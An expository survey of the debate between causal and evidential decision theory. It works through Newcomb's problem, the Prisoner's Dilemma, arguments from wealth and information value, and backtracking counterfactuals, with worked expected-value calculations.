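Causal theorists also argue for taking both boxes by asking what an informed friend would advise. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the friend helped prepare the boxes, knows what the opaque one contains, and will secretly signal which choice is better for the agent. If the opaque box is empty, she will signal "take both", so that the agent at least gets the thousand. If it contains the million, she will again signal "take both", because $1,001,000 is better than $1,000,000. The agent can work out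 this advice without seeing the signal, so it can follow the advice even if she never signals or there is no such friend.

The argument relies on the principle that an agent who knows what a fully informed well-wisher would advise should follow that advice. This is easy to confuse with the principle that an agent should never choose an act it knows isn't the best one. A standard example shows that the second principle is false. Ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and a flood is coming. Blocking the right shaft would save all ten, blocking the wrong one would drown them all, and blocking neither would drown one. Someone who doesn't know where the miners are should block neither shaft, even though a fully informed adviser would never recommend it. The first principle doesn't apply to this rescuer, who doesn't know which shaft the adviser would name, but it does apply to the agent with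 the two boxes, who knows what its friend would say.

An evidential theorist can resist the friend's advice by pointing to the student who didn't want to study. Suppose an adviser with a crystal ball knows whether he will pass. Taking the result as given, she would tell him not to study, whichever result she had seen. Nobody thinks he should therefore stop studying. So the principle about deference needs a restriction, and the two sides disagree about what it should be, just as they do for dominance. The evidential theorist excludes knowledge of anything that the choice is *evidence* about, which rules out the friend's knowledge of the box.

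The argument does make the drawback of the evidential restriction easier to see, though. An evidential agent would take both boxes if it learned what was in the opaque box, whatever the contents. It accepts this and still takes only one box before it learns them.

### Two prisoners who think alike

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard example in game theory, the police hold two suspects in separate rooms and invite each to confess. The version in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives these prison terms for the suspect choosing between the rows, who cares only about their own time in prison.

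| | Partner confesses | Partner stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | 5 years | 0 years |
| Stay silent | 8 years | 1 year |

Confessing shortens a prisoner's sentence by three years if the partner confesses and by one year if the partner doesn't. Neither prisoner can influence the other's choice, so confessing causally dominates silence.

Now suppose that the two think so similarly that each is 80% confident that the other will make the same choice. Counting each year as −1,

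V(confess) = 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −4

V(silent) = 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−8) = −2.4

On Jeffrey's rule the prisoner should stay silent, and the same holds for any confidence above two thirds. Let q be the prisoner's credence that the partner will confess. On the causal rule, the U of confessing is −5q and that of silence is −8q − (1 − q), so confessing is better by 1 + 2q, which is positive whatever q is.

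Gibbard and Harper noticed the connection with Newcomb's problem, and in 1979 Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem for each prisoner. He changed the payoffs to make this plain. Each prisoner may take $1,000, and each gets $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves the thousand alone. The four outcomes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the partner's choice in place of the prediction. The partner may even choose after the prisoner does, as long as neither choice affects the other. The partner only needs to be a somewhat better than random guide to what the prisoner will do, so if Lewis is right, nobody can set Newcomb's problem aside on the ground that there are no brilliant predictors.

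The twins case supports the causal view less well than the smoker case does, since plenty of people think that someone facing a near-copy of themselves should stay silent. For them, Lewis's argument is a reason to take one box. Their position looks strongest when the similarity is perfect, because then the prisoners are certain to serve either five years each or one year each, and one year is obviously better. Howard Sobel, a causal theorist, answered the corresponding argument about a perfectly reliable predictor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he held that certainty doesn't change the character of the problem. An agent who takes one box is sure to get the million, but would have done better by taking both. A causal theorist will likewise say that when both twins stay silent, each serves a year that confessing would have avoided. The evidential theorist replies that a prisoner who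 is certain of the similarity has no reason to give weight to an outcome in which the twins choose differently.

### Effective strategies

While these arguments were developing, the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright made a parallel case for causation itself. She was responding to Bertrand Russell, who had argued in 1912 that the notion of cause has no place in advanced science. Fernandes (2016), in *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, illustrates Russell's worry with 26 billiard balls. Given the positions and velocities of all the balls at one time, Newton's laws fix their positions and velocities at another. The laws relate whole states of the system to each other, work equally well forwards and backwards in time, and don't single out one ball's movement as the cause of another's.

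Cartwright answered in 1979 that we need causal laws to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones. A letter she had received from an insurance company for teachers said that its policyholders live longer on average than people insured elsewhere. The correlation was real, but buying a policy is not an effective way to live longer. Laws that record only how often things occur together can't explain why, because they describe the link between policies and long life in the same way as the link between a good medicine and recovery.

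Cartwright argued that better statistics, such as a comparison of policyholders with other people in the same profession, would not be enough, because we need causal knowledge to choose the comparison. Her example was graduate admissions at Berkeley, which accepted men at a higher rate than women. Within most departments the difference disappeared, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Comparing applicants within a department makes sense because applying to a crowded department is a cause of rejection. If the difference had disappeared when someone sorted the applicants by their skill at roller skating, this would not have cleared the university of discrimination.

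Cartwright used this idea to define an effective strategy. Let each K be a full specification of the other factors that cause or prevent a goal G. A strategy S is effective for G if

Σ P(K) × P(G | S and K) > P(G)

For the smoker, the relevant factor is the lesion. The chance of avoiding cancer is 0.1 with the lesion and 0.9 without it, whether or not the agent smokes. The agent has a 0.5 chance of having the lesion, so the weighted average for abstaining is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, which equals the unconditional chance of avoiding cancer. Abstaining is therefore a good sign that the agent will avoid cancer, but not an effective strategy for avoiding it. We used the same weighted average to calculate U.

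If Cartwright is right, a rational agent needs beliefs about causes. Her formula contains no counterfactuals, so it doesn't follow that the agent needs those too. Her premise is only that some strategies really are effective and others are not, so she didn't have to show that any rule of choice is correct.

Fernandes accepts that premise but explains it in terms of evidence. On her account, taking an umbrella causes Tamsin to stay dry if and only if her deciding to take it in order to stay dry, in an appropriate deliberation, would be adequate grounds for believing that she will stay dry. In the case of the insurance letter, someone who bought a policy in order to live longer would not thereby have good evidence of a long life. Fernandes mainly aims to explain why causation matters to us, rather than to reduce it to something else. Still, an evidential theorist can borrow her account to argue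 that the difference between effective and ineffective strategies is already present in a deliberating agent's evidence.

### What an act is actually worth

Andrew Bacon's 2022 argument starts from the word "expected" in "expected utility" rather than from particular cases. The expected value of a lottery ticket is an average of the sums it might pay. Similarly, Bacon thinks, the expected value of an act should be an average of what its *actual value* might be, where the actual value is roughly how much good the agent would in fact get by doing it. Even an act that nobody performs can have an actual value. If the opaque box is empty, the actual value of one-boxing is nothing and that of two-boxing is $1,000. Averaging these values using the agent's credences about the box gives U. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Bacon concludes that only following causal decision theory maximises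 the expectation of actual value.

V cannot be the average of some other quantity. To see why, suppose that one-boxing has a definite worth in each possibility, and that the average of these figures, weighted by the agent's credences, always equals V(one box).

1. An agent certain that it will one-box and find the million has a V of $1,000,000 for one-boxing, so one-boxing must be worth $1,000,000 in that possibility.
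2. By the same reasoning, one-boxing is worth $0 in the possibility where the agent one-boxes and finds nothing.
3. Now divide the agent's credence equally between the first possibility and one where it two-boxes and the opaque box is empty. Given that it one-boxes, the million is certain, so V is still $1,000,000. The average comes to that figure only if one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 in the two-boxing possibility as well.
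4. Divide the credence instead between the second possibility and the same two-boxing possibility. V is now $0, so one-boxing must be worth $0 in the two-boxing possibility.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other. In a possibility where the agent two-boxes, the value of one-boxing would have to depend on the agent's credences, so it can't be a fact about the possibility itself.

An evidential theorist can deny that an act's desirability is an estimate of anything. Jeffrey's V is the average desirability of the ways in which the act might be true, so possibilities in which the agent does something else are irrelevant to it. Bacon's argument also requires a fact about what an unperformed act would have yielded, which is doubtful if the act is a bet on a coin that nobody tosses. It leads to two-boxing only if we keep the contents of the box fixed when we ask what one-boxing would have brought.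 Someone who thinks the million would have been there if the agent had taken one box can accept everything Bacon says about actual value and still take one box.

### Paying not to know

The other recent argument, which Michael Nielsen published in 2024, concerns free information. If $100 is in one of two closed boxes and an agent has no idea which, choosing now is worth $50 and looking first is worth $100. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good offered a proof that a free look never lowers expected utility. Let E₁ to Eₙ be the things that the agent might learn. If it chooses now, it has to pick one act for all of them, and gets the best of the averages. If it looks first, it can pick the best act for each, and gets the average of the bests, which is at least as high:

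max over acts of Σ P(E) × EU(A|E) ≤ Σ P(E) × [max over acts of EU(A|E)]

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* considers an evidential agent who is offered a free look into the opaque box. The predictor knew about the offer and took the agent's response into account. If the agent looks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees, and the predictor has probably foreseen this. With R = 0.9, looking therefore has the same news value as two-boxing, $101,000, while declining the offer and taking one box has a news value of $900,000. So the agent refuses the look, and would pay up to $799,000 to stop someone from showing it the contents. Looking does a causal agent no harm, since it would take both boxes anyway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Nielsen concludes that only causal decision theory respects the value of information.

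The evidential theorist will say that the look isn't free, because looking is strong evidence that the box is empty. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the independence of acts and states among the assumptions of Good's theorem. For an evidential theorist, the contents of the box aren't independent of the choice in the relevant sense.

Causal agents sometimes refuse free information too. In a case called "Rain", the agent chooses between a black box and a white one, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. The weather is unrelated to what the boxes contain. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected the agent to look, and $2 in the white box if she didn't. The agent thinks these equally likely. If it doesn't look, it will take the white box, with an expected payoff of $1. If it does look, it will become confident that the predictor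 expected this and take the black box. By its present credences, the expected payoff of looking is only $0.50, so an agent following the causal rule won't look.

In another case, a psychologist has put $1 in whichever box she thinks the agent would pick without any evidence, and someone offers the agent a note that is 90% likely to name the right box. An agent who trusts the psychologist expects $1 if it ignores the note and $0.90 if it reads it. If these counterexamples work, Nielsen's result can hold only under conditions that exclude them. The problem in "Rain" is that the decision to look changes the agent's opinion about the boxes, apart from anything it sees through the window.

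The argument relies on the rule of always gathering free evidence, which is open to dispute. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, argues that the rule fails on some views of what evidence is and on nonclassical theories of decision, and defends a replacement for agents who are "resolute". An evidential theorist who rejects the rule in Newcomb's problem is therefore not alone in questioning it, but still has to defend paying $799,000 to stay ignorant.

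## The evidential view: judge an act by what it would tell you

Evidential theorists are willing to defend paying $799,000 to stay ignorant because they think their rule has large advantages elsewhere. It uses one kind of probability, and people who follow it in Newcomb's problem can expect to leave much richer. Its best-known recent defender is the Cambridge philosopher Arif Ahmed. In *Evidential Decision Theory*, Ahmed (2021) argues that people will decide better if they think about what their decisions reveal instead of what they cause.

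### One kind of probability

An agent can apply Jeffrey's rule using only its credences and the values it puts on outcomes. Gibbard and Harper's causal rule also requires credences in counterfactuals, and philosophers disagree about what makes a counterfactual true. Other causal rules require knowing which states the act can influence, and philosophers disagree about causation too. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* counts this in favor of the evidential view, because probabilistic independence has an exact definition and causal influence does not.

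In one of the chapter's examples, an agent chooses between £10 for sure and a coin toss that pays £20 on heads and nothing on tails. Nobody will toss the coin if the agent takes the £10, so it is hard to find states to put at the top of the table. On Jeffrey's rule, the agent can skip the states and use the probability of each outcome given the act. The toss is then worth 0.5 × £20 + 0.5 × £0 = £10. This works whether or not there is a fact about how an untossed coin would have landed, the issue that caused trouble for the formula for U.

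In *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, the MIT philosopher Paul Horwich (1985) conceded that our intuitions about familiar decisions can't settle the matter, since the two theories agree there. He thought theoretical considerations of this kind had to decide it. He rejected the causal approach because it is more complex, implies that in some situations every available act is irrational, has an arbitrary bias about time, and separates what an agent ought to do from what the agent ought to hope for.

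Newcomb's problem illustrates the last two complaints. A causal agent ignores the strong correlation between its act and the million because the predictor has already acted, but it would take an equally strong correlation into account if its act were going to produce the million. And an agent that intends to take both boxes should hope to find that it takes only one, since that would mean it was probably rich. A causal theorist can accept both descriptions and reply that the bias isn't arbitrary, because our acts influence the future and not the past. Stalnaker had already held that an act can be good evidence of something without being a way to get it. Horwich's appeal to simplicity is harder to dismiss, but it supports the evidential rule only if the rule's verdicts are acceptable.

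### The same value from any table

The usual table for Newcomb's problem has a column for each prediction, but Nozick's other table sorts the possibilities by whether the predictor is right. With R = 0.9, its payoffs have these conditional probabilities.

| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 (0.9) | $0 (0.1) |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 (0.9) | $1,001,000 (0.1) |

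V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(two boxes) = 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000

These figures are the same as those from the usual table. Only the two cells in the bottom row have moved in the new table, and each payoff has the same conditional probability as before.

The same thing happens with any other way of dividing up the possibilities. As *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* explains, Jeffrey's theory implies that

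V(A) = Σ P(S|A) × V(A and S)

for every set of states of which exactly one must hold. To see why the choice of states makes no difference, divide a state S according to whether some further claim T is true. V(A and S) is itself an average of V(A and S and T) and V(A and S and not-T), with weights P(T|A and S) and P(not-T|A and S). Multiplying the first weight by P(S|A) gives P(S and T|A), which is the weight that the smaller state would have had anyway. So dividing a state never changes the total. Any two tables must agree, because we can divide the states of each until both have become the same, more detailed table.

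A rule that uses unconditional credences in the states does not have this property. With the usual table, the agent uses the same credence p that the million is there for both acts, so two-boxing has the higher expected value by $1,000. With the new table, the agent uses the same credence of 0.9 that the predictor is right for both acts, and one-boxing comes out ahead by $799,000. Anyone using such a rule therefore has to rule out one of the tables. Causal theorists rule out the second because the act affects whether the prediction is right, so they need a view about causes before they can calculate.

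Gibbard and Harper's formula avoids this problem in another way. "If the agent took one box, the predictor would be right" is true just when the predictor expected one-boxing, so its probability is p. For two-boxing the corresponding probability is 1 − p. The second table then gives

U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(two boxes) = (1 − p) × $1,000 + p × $1,001,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

which again matches the first table. A causal theorist can therefore have a rule that works with either table, but only by using counterfactuals. The evidential theorist gets this from ordinary conditional probability.

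### Why expecting more money is reason enough

Lewis charged that an agent who follows Jeffrey's rule manages the news. Weirich's (2015) review of Ahmed's 2014 book, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, describes the dispute as one between "efficacious" options, which have good effects, and "auspicious" options, which are good news. An evidential theorist will say that this makes the auspicious option sound more frivolous than it is.

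Suppose an agent wants to know how much money it will have if it takes one box. Isaacs and Levinstein, speaking for the evidential theorist, say that the agent only wants to consider possibilities in which it does the act, and P(S|A) is how likely S is among those. The agent finds that it can expect far more money if it takes one box than if it takes both. If all it wants is money, the evidential theorist thinks this is the only reason it could have for choosing. A causal theorist will point out that the agent would have had another $1,000 if it had taken both. The evidential theorist can reply that the agent wanted to be rich, not to do better than it would have done otherwise.

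Isaacs and Levinstein still think the rule goes wrong, and offer a case without a mysterious predictor. Kidnappers toss a fair coin, and will free their prisoner, John, if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before doing either, they put him through two rounds with a signal light. In each round the light is green with probability 0.9 if the coin landed heads, and red with probability 0.9 if it landed tails. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. They then erase his memory. John knows that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

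If John doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that he faces torture. If he pays, the red light he sees may be one he rigged, which makes it weaker evidence of tails. In a version where the lights also vary in brightness, so that no two flashes look alike, his credence in torture is about 0.87 if he pays. If he dreads torture enough, paying has the higher news value. But the coin has already landed, so paying the dollar only makes the signal less reliable.

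This is a harder case for the evidential theorist than Newcomb's problem, because people who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't. The evidential theorist could respond by requiring that an act still look best to an agent who is sure of choosing it. Isaacs and Levinstein think this requirement would plausibly change the verdict, but they object that it sometimes rules out every available act.

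### The argument from wealth

One-boxers have a taunt for their opponents: "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Lewis used it as the title of a short paper in 1981, and Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, call it the best-known argument for evidential decision theory. It needs the assumption that the theory favours taking one box, which some of the theory's friends deny. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, reproduces Ahmed and Price's version, which runs roughly as follows:

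1. One-boxers get more on average than two-boxers.
2. Everybody can see that this is so.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So causal decision theory commits anyone who faces the problem to an option that foreseeably does worse.

Ahmed and Price add that if everyone knows a strategy does better on average, following it is rational, even if causal decision theory implies otherwise.

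If many people play with R = 0.9, the average returns match the two news values, $900,000 for one-boxers and $101,000 for two-boxers. A single two-boxer might be lucky. But in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, the one-boxer points out that luck matters less as the number of rounds grows, because the probability that the average return is close to the expected return approaches 1.

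Step 4 doesn't yet imply that two-boxing is irrational. One might add the premise that an act is rational if and only if it has the highest expected return. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, objects that an act's expected return, computed this way, is its news value, so the added premise would be evidential decision theory itself. Wells thinks the argument is stronger as an inference to the best explanation: one-boxers are richer, and the best explanation is that they choose rationally and two-boxers don't.

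### What the two-boxers had a chance to win

Gibbard and Harper, and later Lewis, offered another explanation, that the game rewards irrationality. In Lewis's phrase, the irrational choice is "pre-rewarded". A one-boxer who leaves with the million would have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. A two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 did as well as possible, since taking only one box would have left them with nothing.

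Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, thinks readers often misunderstand this reply. The predictor rewards people it expects to take one box, without checking whether they are rational. Causal theorists think taking one box is irrational. Greene advises them to accept that rational agents end up worse off here, without suggesting that the predictor is out to punish those agents.

Wells supports the reply with a game he calls "Bluecomb". An observer looks at each player and puts $1 million in the opaque box if the player seems to have blue eyes. Suppose blue-eyed people happen to take one box and everyone else takes both. The one-boxers get rich, but nobody would conclude that they chose well. They are rich because of their eyes, and each gave up $1,000 by taking only one box. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem relies on a brain scan, the one-boxers are likewise rich because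 of a feature of their brains.

Wells recognises, though, that the games differ because players in Bluecomb know the colour of their own eyes. Once a green-eyed player takes this into account, one-boxing is no longer evidence of a million, and under Jeffrey's rule the player should take both boxes. Newcomb's agent doesn't know what the scan showed, and its choice is its best evidence of the result. So Bluecomb shows that a group's wealth can be a bad guide to what its members should do, but evidential theorists already accepted that.

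In *Why ain'cha rich?*, a commentary on Ahmed's 2014 book, Schwarz says Ahmed grants that two-boxing is best given whatever is in the box, but thinks this is beside the point. In Ahmed's view, causal theorists merely have an intuition that it matters how things would have gone otherwise, and they stick to it even though people who ignore such things consistently do better. Schwarz replies that evidential theorists also rely on an intuition, and give up a guaranteed $1,000 for it.

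Another answer is to question the claim that poor two-boxers had no opportunity to get rich. In a "Frankfurt case", an example from the literature on free will, a person does something for their own reasons while an unseen controller stands ready to step in if they waver. Defenders of these cases say the person could not have done otherwise. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* argues that anyone who agrees the controller takes away the person's opportunities can't also excuse the two-boxers by saying they had no opportunity to get rich.

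The two-boxer in Gallow's dialogue eventually compares how much each player's choice added, rather than how much money each player ends up with. At R = 0.9, the one-boxer expects to play rounds with an average of $901,000 available, of which she takes $900,000 and leaves $1,000. The two-boxer expects rounds with an average of $101,000 available, and she takes it all. On this measure, the one-boxer may end up richer without having chosen better, just as someone who inherits a fortune and loses a little of it may be richer than a good investor without being better at investing.

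Judging choices this way can cost the player money. Suppose envelope Y contains $20, and envelope X contains $100 if a predictor with 90% accuracy expected the player to take Y, and nothing otherwise. Taking X brings in $10 on average, when Y would have brought in $20, so it wastes $10. Taking Y brings in $20, when X would have brought in $90 on average, so it wastes $70. The two-boxer concludes that she should take X, and on average she ends up with half as much as her friend, who takes Y.

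### When both boxes are transparent

Gibbard and Harper also described a variant in which the agent learns what is in the opaque box before deciding whether to take the thousand. Later writers usually make both boxes transparent. The predictor still puts in the million only if it expects the agent to leave the thousand.

An evidential agent now takes both boxes, as it would after a free look into the opaque one, and so does a causal agent. An accurate predictor will have foreseen this, so both agents usually find one box empty and leave with $1,000. People who would leave the thousand behind even when they could see the million usually find the million there, so they can raise the "why aren't you rich?" objection against evidential theorists.

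Greene concludes from this that one-boxers' wealth in the original problem can't vindicate evidential decision theory, because the theory's success doesn't generalise. Greene wants a "success-first" theory, one whose followers do well in both versions. He compares studying decisions to testing a medicine, where the result depends on what the experimenter varies and what they hold fixed.

| What we vary | What we hold fixed | Original problem | Both boxes transparent |
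|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Everything the act doesn't cause | Take both | Take both |
| The act | Everything the act isn't evidence about | Take one | Take both |
| The agent's decision theory | Everything the theory doesn't cause | Take one | Take one |

The top row gives the causal verdicts and the middle row the evidential ones. Greene prefers the bottom row. He assumes that an agent's decision theory influences what an accurate predictor expects, so adopting a different theory would change what is in the box. It wouldn't change whether the agent has the cancer-causing lesion, so Greene can recommend both one-boxing and smoking without Jeffrey's rule.

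Evidential theorists answer that the transparent game doesn't offer everyone the same choice. Ahmed and the one-boxer in Gallow's dialogue both give this answer. Two people face the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. Someone who sees an empty box has different evidence from someone who sees a million, so comparing their winnings isn't fair. The comparison is fair in the original problem because nobody can see into the opaque box. On Ahmed's account, an option is "foreseeably" worse only if the agent could foresee this from what they know when they choose. Someone who sees an empty box knows that leaving the thousand behind would bring nothing.

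Schwarz accepts that evidential agents don't do foreseeably worse in this sense, but asks why this sense is the relevant one. Judging a rule by the returns an agent should expect, given its evidence and its act, amounts to checking whether the rule agrees with Jeffrey's. The argument originally appealed to people because anyone could compare the winners and losers without first assuming a theory. If evidential theorists rely on that appeal, they have to explain away the rich people in the transparent game. Otherwise, their argument will persuade only people who already accept their theory.

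### Games in which evidential agents end up poorer

Lewis looked for a problem in which the causal side could use the taunt and thought there wasn't one, but Frank Arntzenius proposed one in 2008. In his example, the Yankees win 90% of their baseball games against the Red Sox, and the agent must bet on one team before each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor announces whether the agent will win it.

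If the announcement is "win", the evidential agent will win $1 by backing the Yankees or $2 by backing the Red Sox. If it is "lose", the agent will lose $2 on the Yankees or $1 on the Red Sox. The agent therefore backs the Red Sox either way, and over many games it loses an average of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 a game. According to Arntzenius, causal agents back the Yankees and gain an average of $0.70 a game.

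Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent, and that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of bets. Wells, himself a causal theorist, explains what is wrong with the averages. Among people who have heard "win", those who back the Red Sox always do better, and the same is true among people who have heard "lose". Backing the Red Sox does look worse before the announcement, but Jeffrey's rule doesn't recommend it then. The causal agent also has trouble, because if it hears "lose" and is sure that it will back the Yankees, it can infer that the Yankees will lose, and then it should back the Red Sox.

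Wells offers a replacement meant to give everyone an equal opportunity. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or, absurdly, pay $3,000 for it. A predictor has already guessed whether the agent will pay. The predictor turned a light on if the box holds the cheque and it expected the agent to take the box for free, and left the light off if the box holds the bill and it expected the agent to pay. In the other two cases, it tossed a coin to set the light. The agent sees the light before choosing unless it pays $2,000 not to.

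With a perfect predictor, the news values after looking are as follows.

| | Pays $3,000 for the box | Takes the box for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

When the light is on, for example, paying would guarantee that the box holds the cheque, because a predictor who expected payment would have switched the light off for a bill. So an evidential agent who looks will pay for the box whatever it sees. It can work this out before looking. Paying for the box is worth −$2,000 on average and taking it for free is worth $1,000, so the agent pays the $2,000 fee, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. Although the coin gives both agents the same chance of a cheque, a causal agent looks at the light, takes the box for free in any case and gains $1,000 on average.

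An evidential agent would do just as well as a causal one if it could bind itself in advance to take the box for free. But Wells points out that causal agents can't bind themselves in this game either, and don't need to.

Ahmed replied in 2020 that the two agents don't face the same decision at the start, because each knows which theory it will follow later and so has different evidence about what it will do. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with him. Weatherson disagrees, pointing out that the agents in Newcomb's problem also have different expectations. The causal agent thinks its box is probably empty, and the evidential agent thinks its box is probably full. If that sort of difference makes a comparison unfair, the argument from wealth fails in the case it was designed for.

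Weatherson also describes a game in which the agents don't differ in this way when their choices diverge. A fair coin lands, the player sees it, and the player then says "Up" or "Down". A demon who hasn't seen the coin, but has predicted the player's plan for each result, hears this and guesses how the coin landed. The player's payoffs are:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
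| Heads, says Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, says Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, says Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, says Down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone says Up after heads. After tails, an evidential player reasons that if it says Down, the demon will have expected this and will guess correctly, for a payoff of 44. If it says Up, the demon will have expected Up in both cases, will have learned nothing and will guess at random, for an average of 34. So the player says Down. But the demon can then tell the two results apart, so the player gets only 40 after heads and averages 42 over the whole game. The version of causal theory that Gallow has defended recommends Up after tails as well. Players who follow it average 127, because the demon has to guess at random.

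Weatherson doesn't take this to refute evidential decision theory. If the prize of 400 were less than 60, the evidential players would end up richer. But the theories disagree only about what to do after tails, and the size of that prize has no bearing on that choice. He concludes that evidential theorists can't coherently appeal to wealth, because how rich a theory makes its followers can depend on things the theory treats as irrelevant to the choice.

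Bales (2018) argues in *Richness and Rationality* that the argument from wealth leads to deadlock, and Schwarz attributes the deadlock to the choice of whom to compare. One-boxers are richer if we compare people with the same evidence, but two-boxers are always $1,000 ahead if we compare people with the same amount in the opaque box. Schwarz prefers the second comparison but admits he can't justify it without begging the question, and he thinks Ahmed can't justify the first one either. An evidential theorist can still say that expecting to be richer is a reason to take one box, but pointing to rich one-boxers won't convince someone who wants to know what those same people would have had if they had taken both.

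## Counterfactual arguments for taking one box

Some one-boxers argue that the two-boxers would have had a million dollars if they had taken one box. They agree with Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper that an agent should consider what would happen if it took each action, but they think the causal theorists are wrong about what would happen.

### If the agent took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it

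Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, defended taking one box using *backtracking* counterfactuals, which let the past differ to fit the supposed act. People use them in everyday speech. *Two-boxing is irrational* borrows an example from the philosopher Kent Bach about a man who insists on eight hours' sleep. After sleeping from midnight to 8am, he can truly say that if he had got up at 6am, he would have gone to bed at 10pm. He doesn't mean that getting up early would have influenced his bedtime.

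Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, gives a similar argument about the boxes, which he takes from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga:

1. If the agent took both boxes, the predictor would have predicted this.
2. If the agent took both boxes and the predictor had predicted this, the opaque box would be empty.
3. So if the agent took both boxes, the opaque box would be empty.

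A parallel argument shows that if the agent took one box, the million would be there. Craig and Plantinga took the predictor to be God, but Horgan's predictor only has to be very reliable. The problem stipulates the second step, and the conclusion follows from the first two, so a two-boxer has to reject the first step or its counterpart for one-boxing.

Whether the first step is true depends on which possible world counts as nearest. Suppose the agent in fact takes one box and finds the million. In one world where it takes both, the past is the same as in the actual world, so the million is still there and the predictor has made a mistake. In another, the predictor is still accurate, so it foresaw the choice and left the box empty. According to Craig, Horgan thought keeping the predictor accurate mattered more than matching the past exactly, so he counted the second world as nearer.

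Horgan accepted that the contents of the box don't causally depend on the act, but he thought another kind of dependence was at least as important. If the agent is certain that the prediction is correct, then whether the box is full or empty follows logically from what the agent does.

### The calculation with backtracking counterfactuals

We can put Horgan's counterfactuals into Gibbard and Harper's formula for U without changing anything else. If the predictor is sometimes wrong, we also have to decide how to treat the cases where it is. The simplest approach is to hold fixed whether the predictor is right and let the prediction vary with the act. "If the agent took one box, the million would be there" is then true exactly when the predictor is in fact right, so the agent's credence in it is R. "If the agent took both boxes, the million would be there" is true exactly when the predictor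 is wrong, so the agent's credence in it is 1 − R.

Suppose again that the agent has R = 0.9 and thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both, but that we now hold fixed whether the predictor is right instead of what the box contains. The agent has credence 0.45 that it will take both boxes and the predictor will be right. In that case, if it had taken one box, it would have found the million. It has credence 0.05 that it will take both and the predictor will be wrong, in which case it would have found nothing if it had taken one. Adding the cases in which the agent does take one box gives a credence of 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9 that taking one box would yield the million and 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1 that it would yield nothing.

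| What we hold fixed | P(one box □→ million) | P(two boxes □→ million) | U(one box) | U(two boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contents of the box | 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Whether the predictor is right | 0.9 | 0.1 | $900,000 | $101,000 |

The bottom row gives the same values as Jeffrey's rule. This follows from Gibbard and Harper's own result that P(A □→ S) equals P(S|A) whenever the counterfactual is probabilistically independent of the act. On the backtracking reading, the counterfactual is true exactly when the predictor is right, and the predictor is right with probability R whichever act the agent performs. The counterfactual is therefore independent of the act, and U equals V for every value of R.

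We could instead assume that the predictor would have been right about any act the agent didn't perform, even if it was wrong about the act the agent did perform. The credences would then depend on how likely the agent thought each act was, but one-boxing would still have a much higher expected value.

Backtracking also affects the dominance argument. Gibbard and Harper allowed dominance reasoning only for states that would be the same whichever act the agent performed. If counterfactuals backtrack, whether the million is in the box depends on the act, so the argument can't use that state. Whether the predictor is right would not depend on the act, but neither act dominates, because taking one box is better if the predictor is right and taking both is better if it is wrong.

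John Martin Fischer has claimed that a two-boxer can accept these backtracking counterfactuals and still rely on dominance. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, argues that this fails, and describes the usual view that the counterfactuals decide the matter. To use dominance while granting that the box would have been empty, the two-boxer would need some reason other than the counterfactuals to hold its contents fixed.

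### Jumping from a building with no net

Causal theorists usually reply that backtracking is the wrong way to read a counterfactual when making a decision. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, explains the difference between causal and backtracking readings using an example from Frank Jackson. You are standing on top of a building with no safety net below. A friend says that if you were to jump, you would die. You answer that you don't have a death wish, so if you were to jump, there would be a net and you would live.

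Neither of you seems to have said anything false, although the two counterfactuals have the same "if" clause and incompatible conclusions. The standard explanation is that your friend holds fixed the absence of a net and considers what jumping would lead to, while you hold fixed your wish to live and consider what would have had to happen before you would jump. Jackson himself thought that you had confused a counterfactual with an indicative conditional, and that your remark is false if we read it as a counterfactual.

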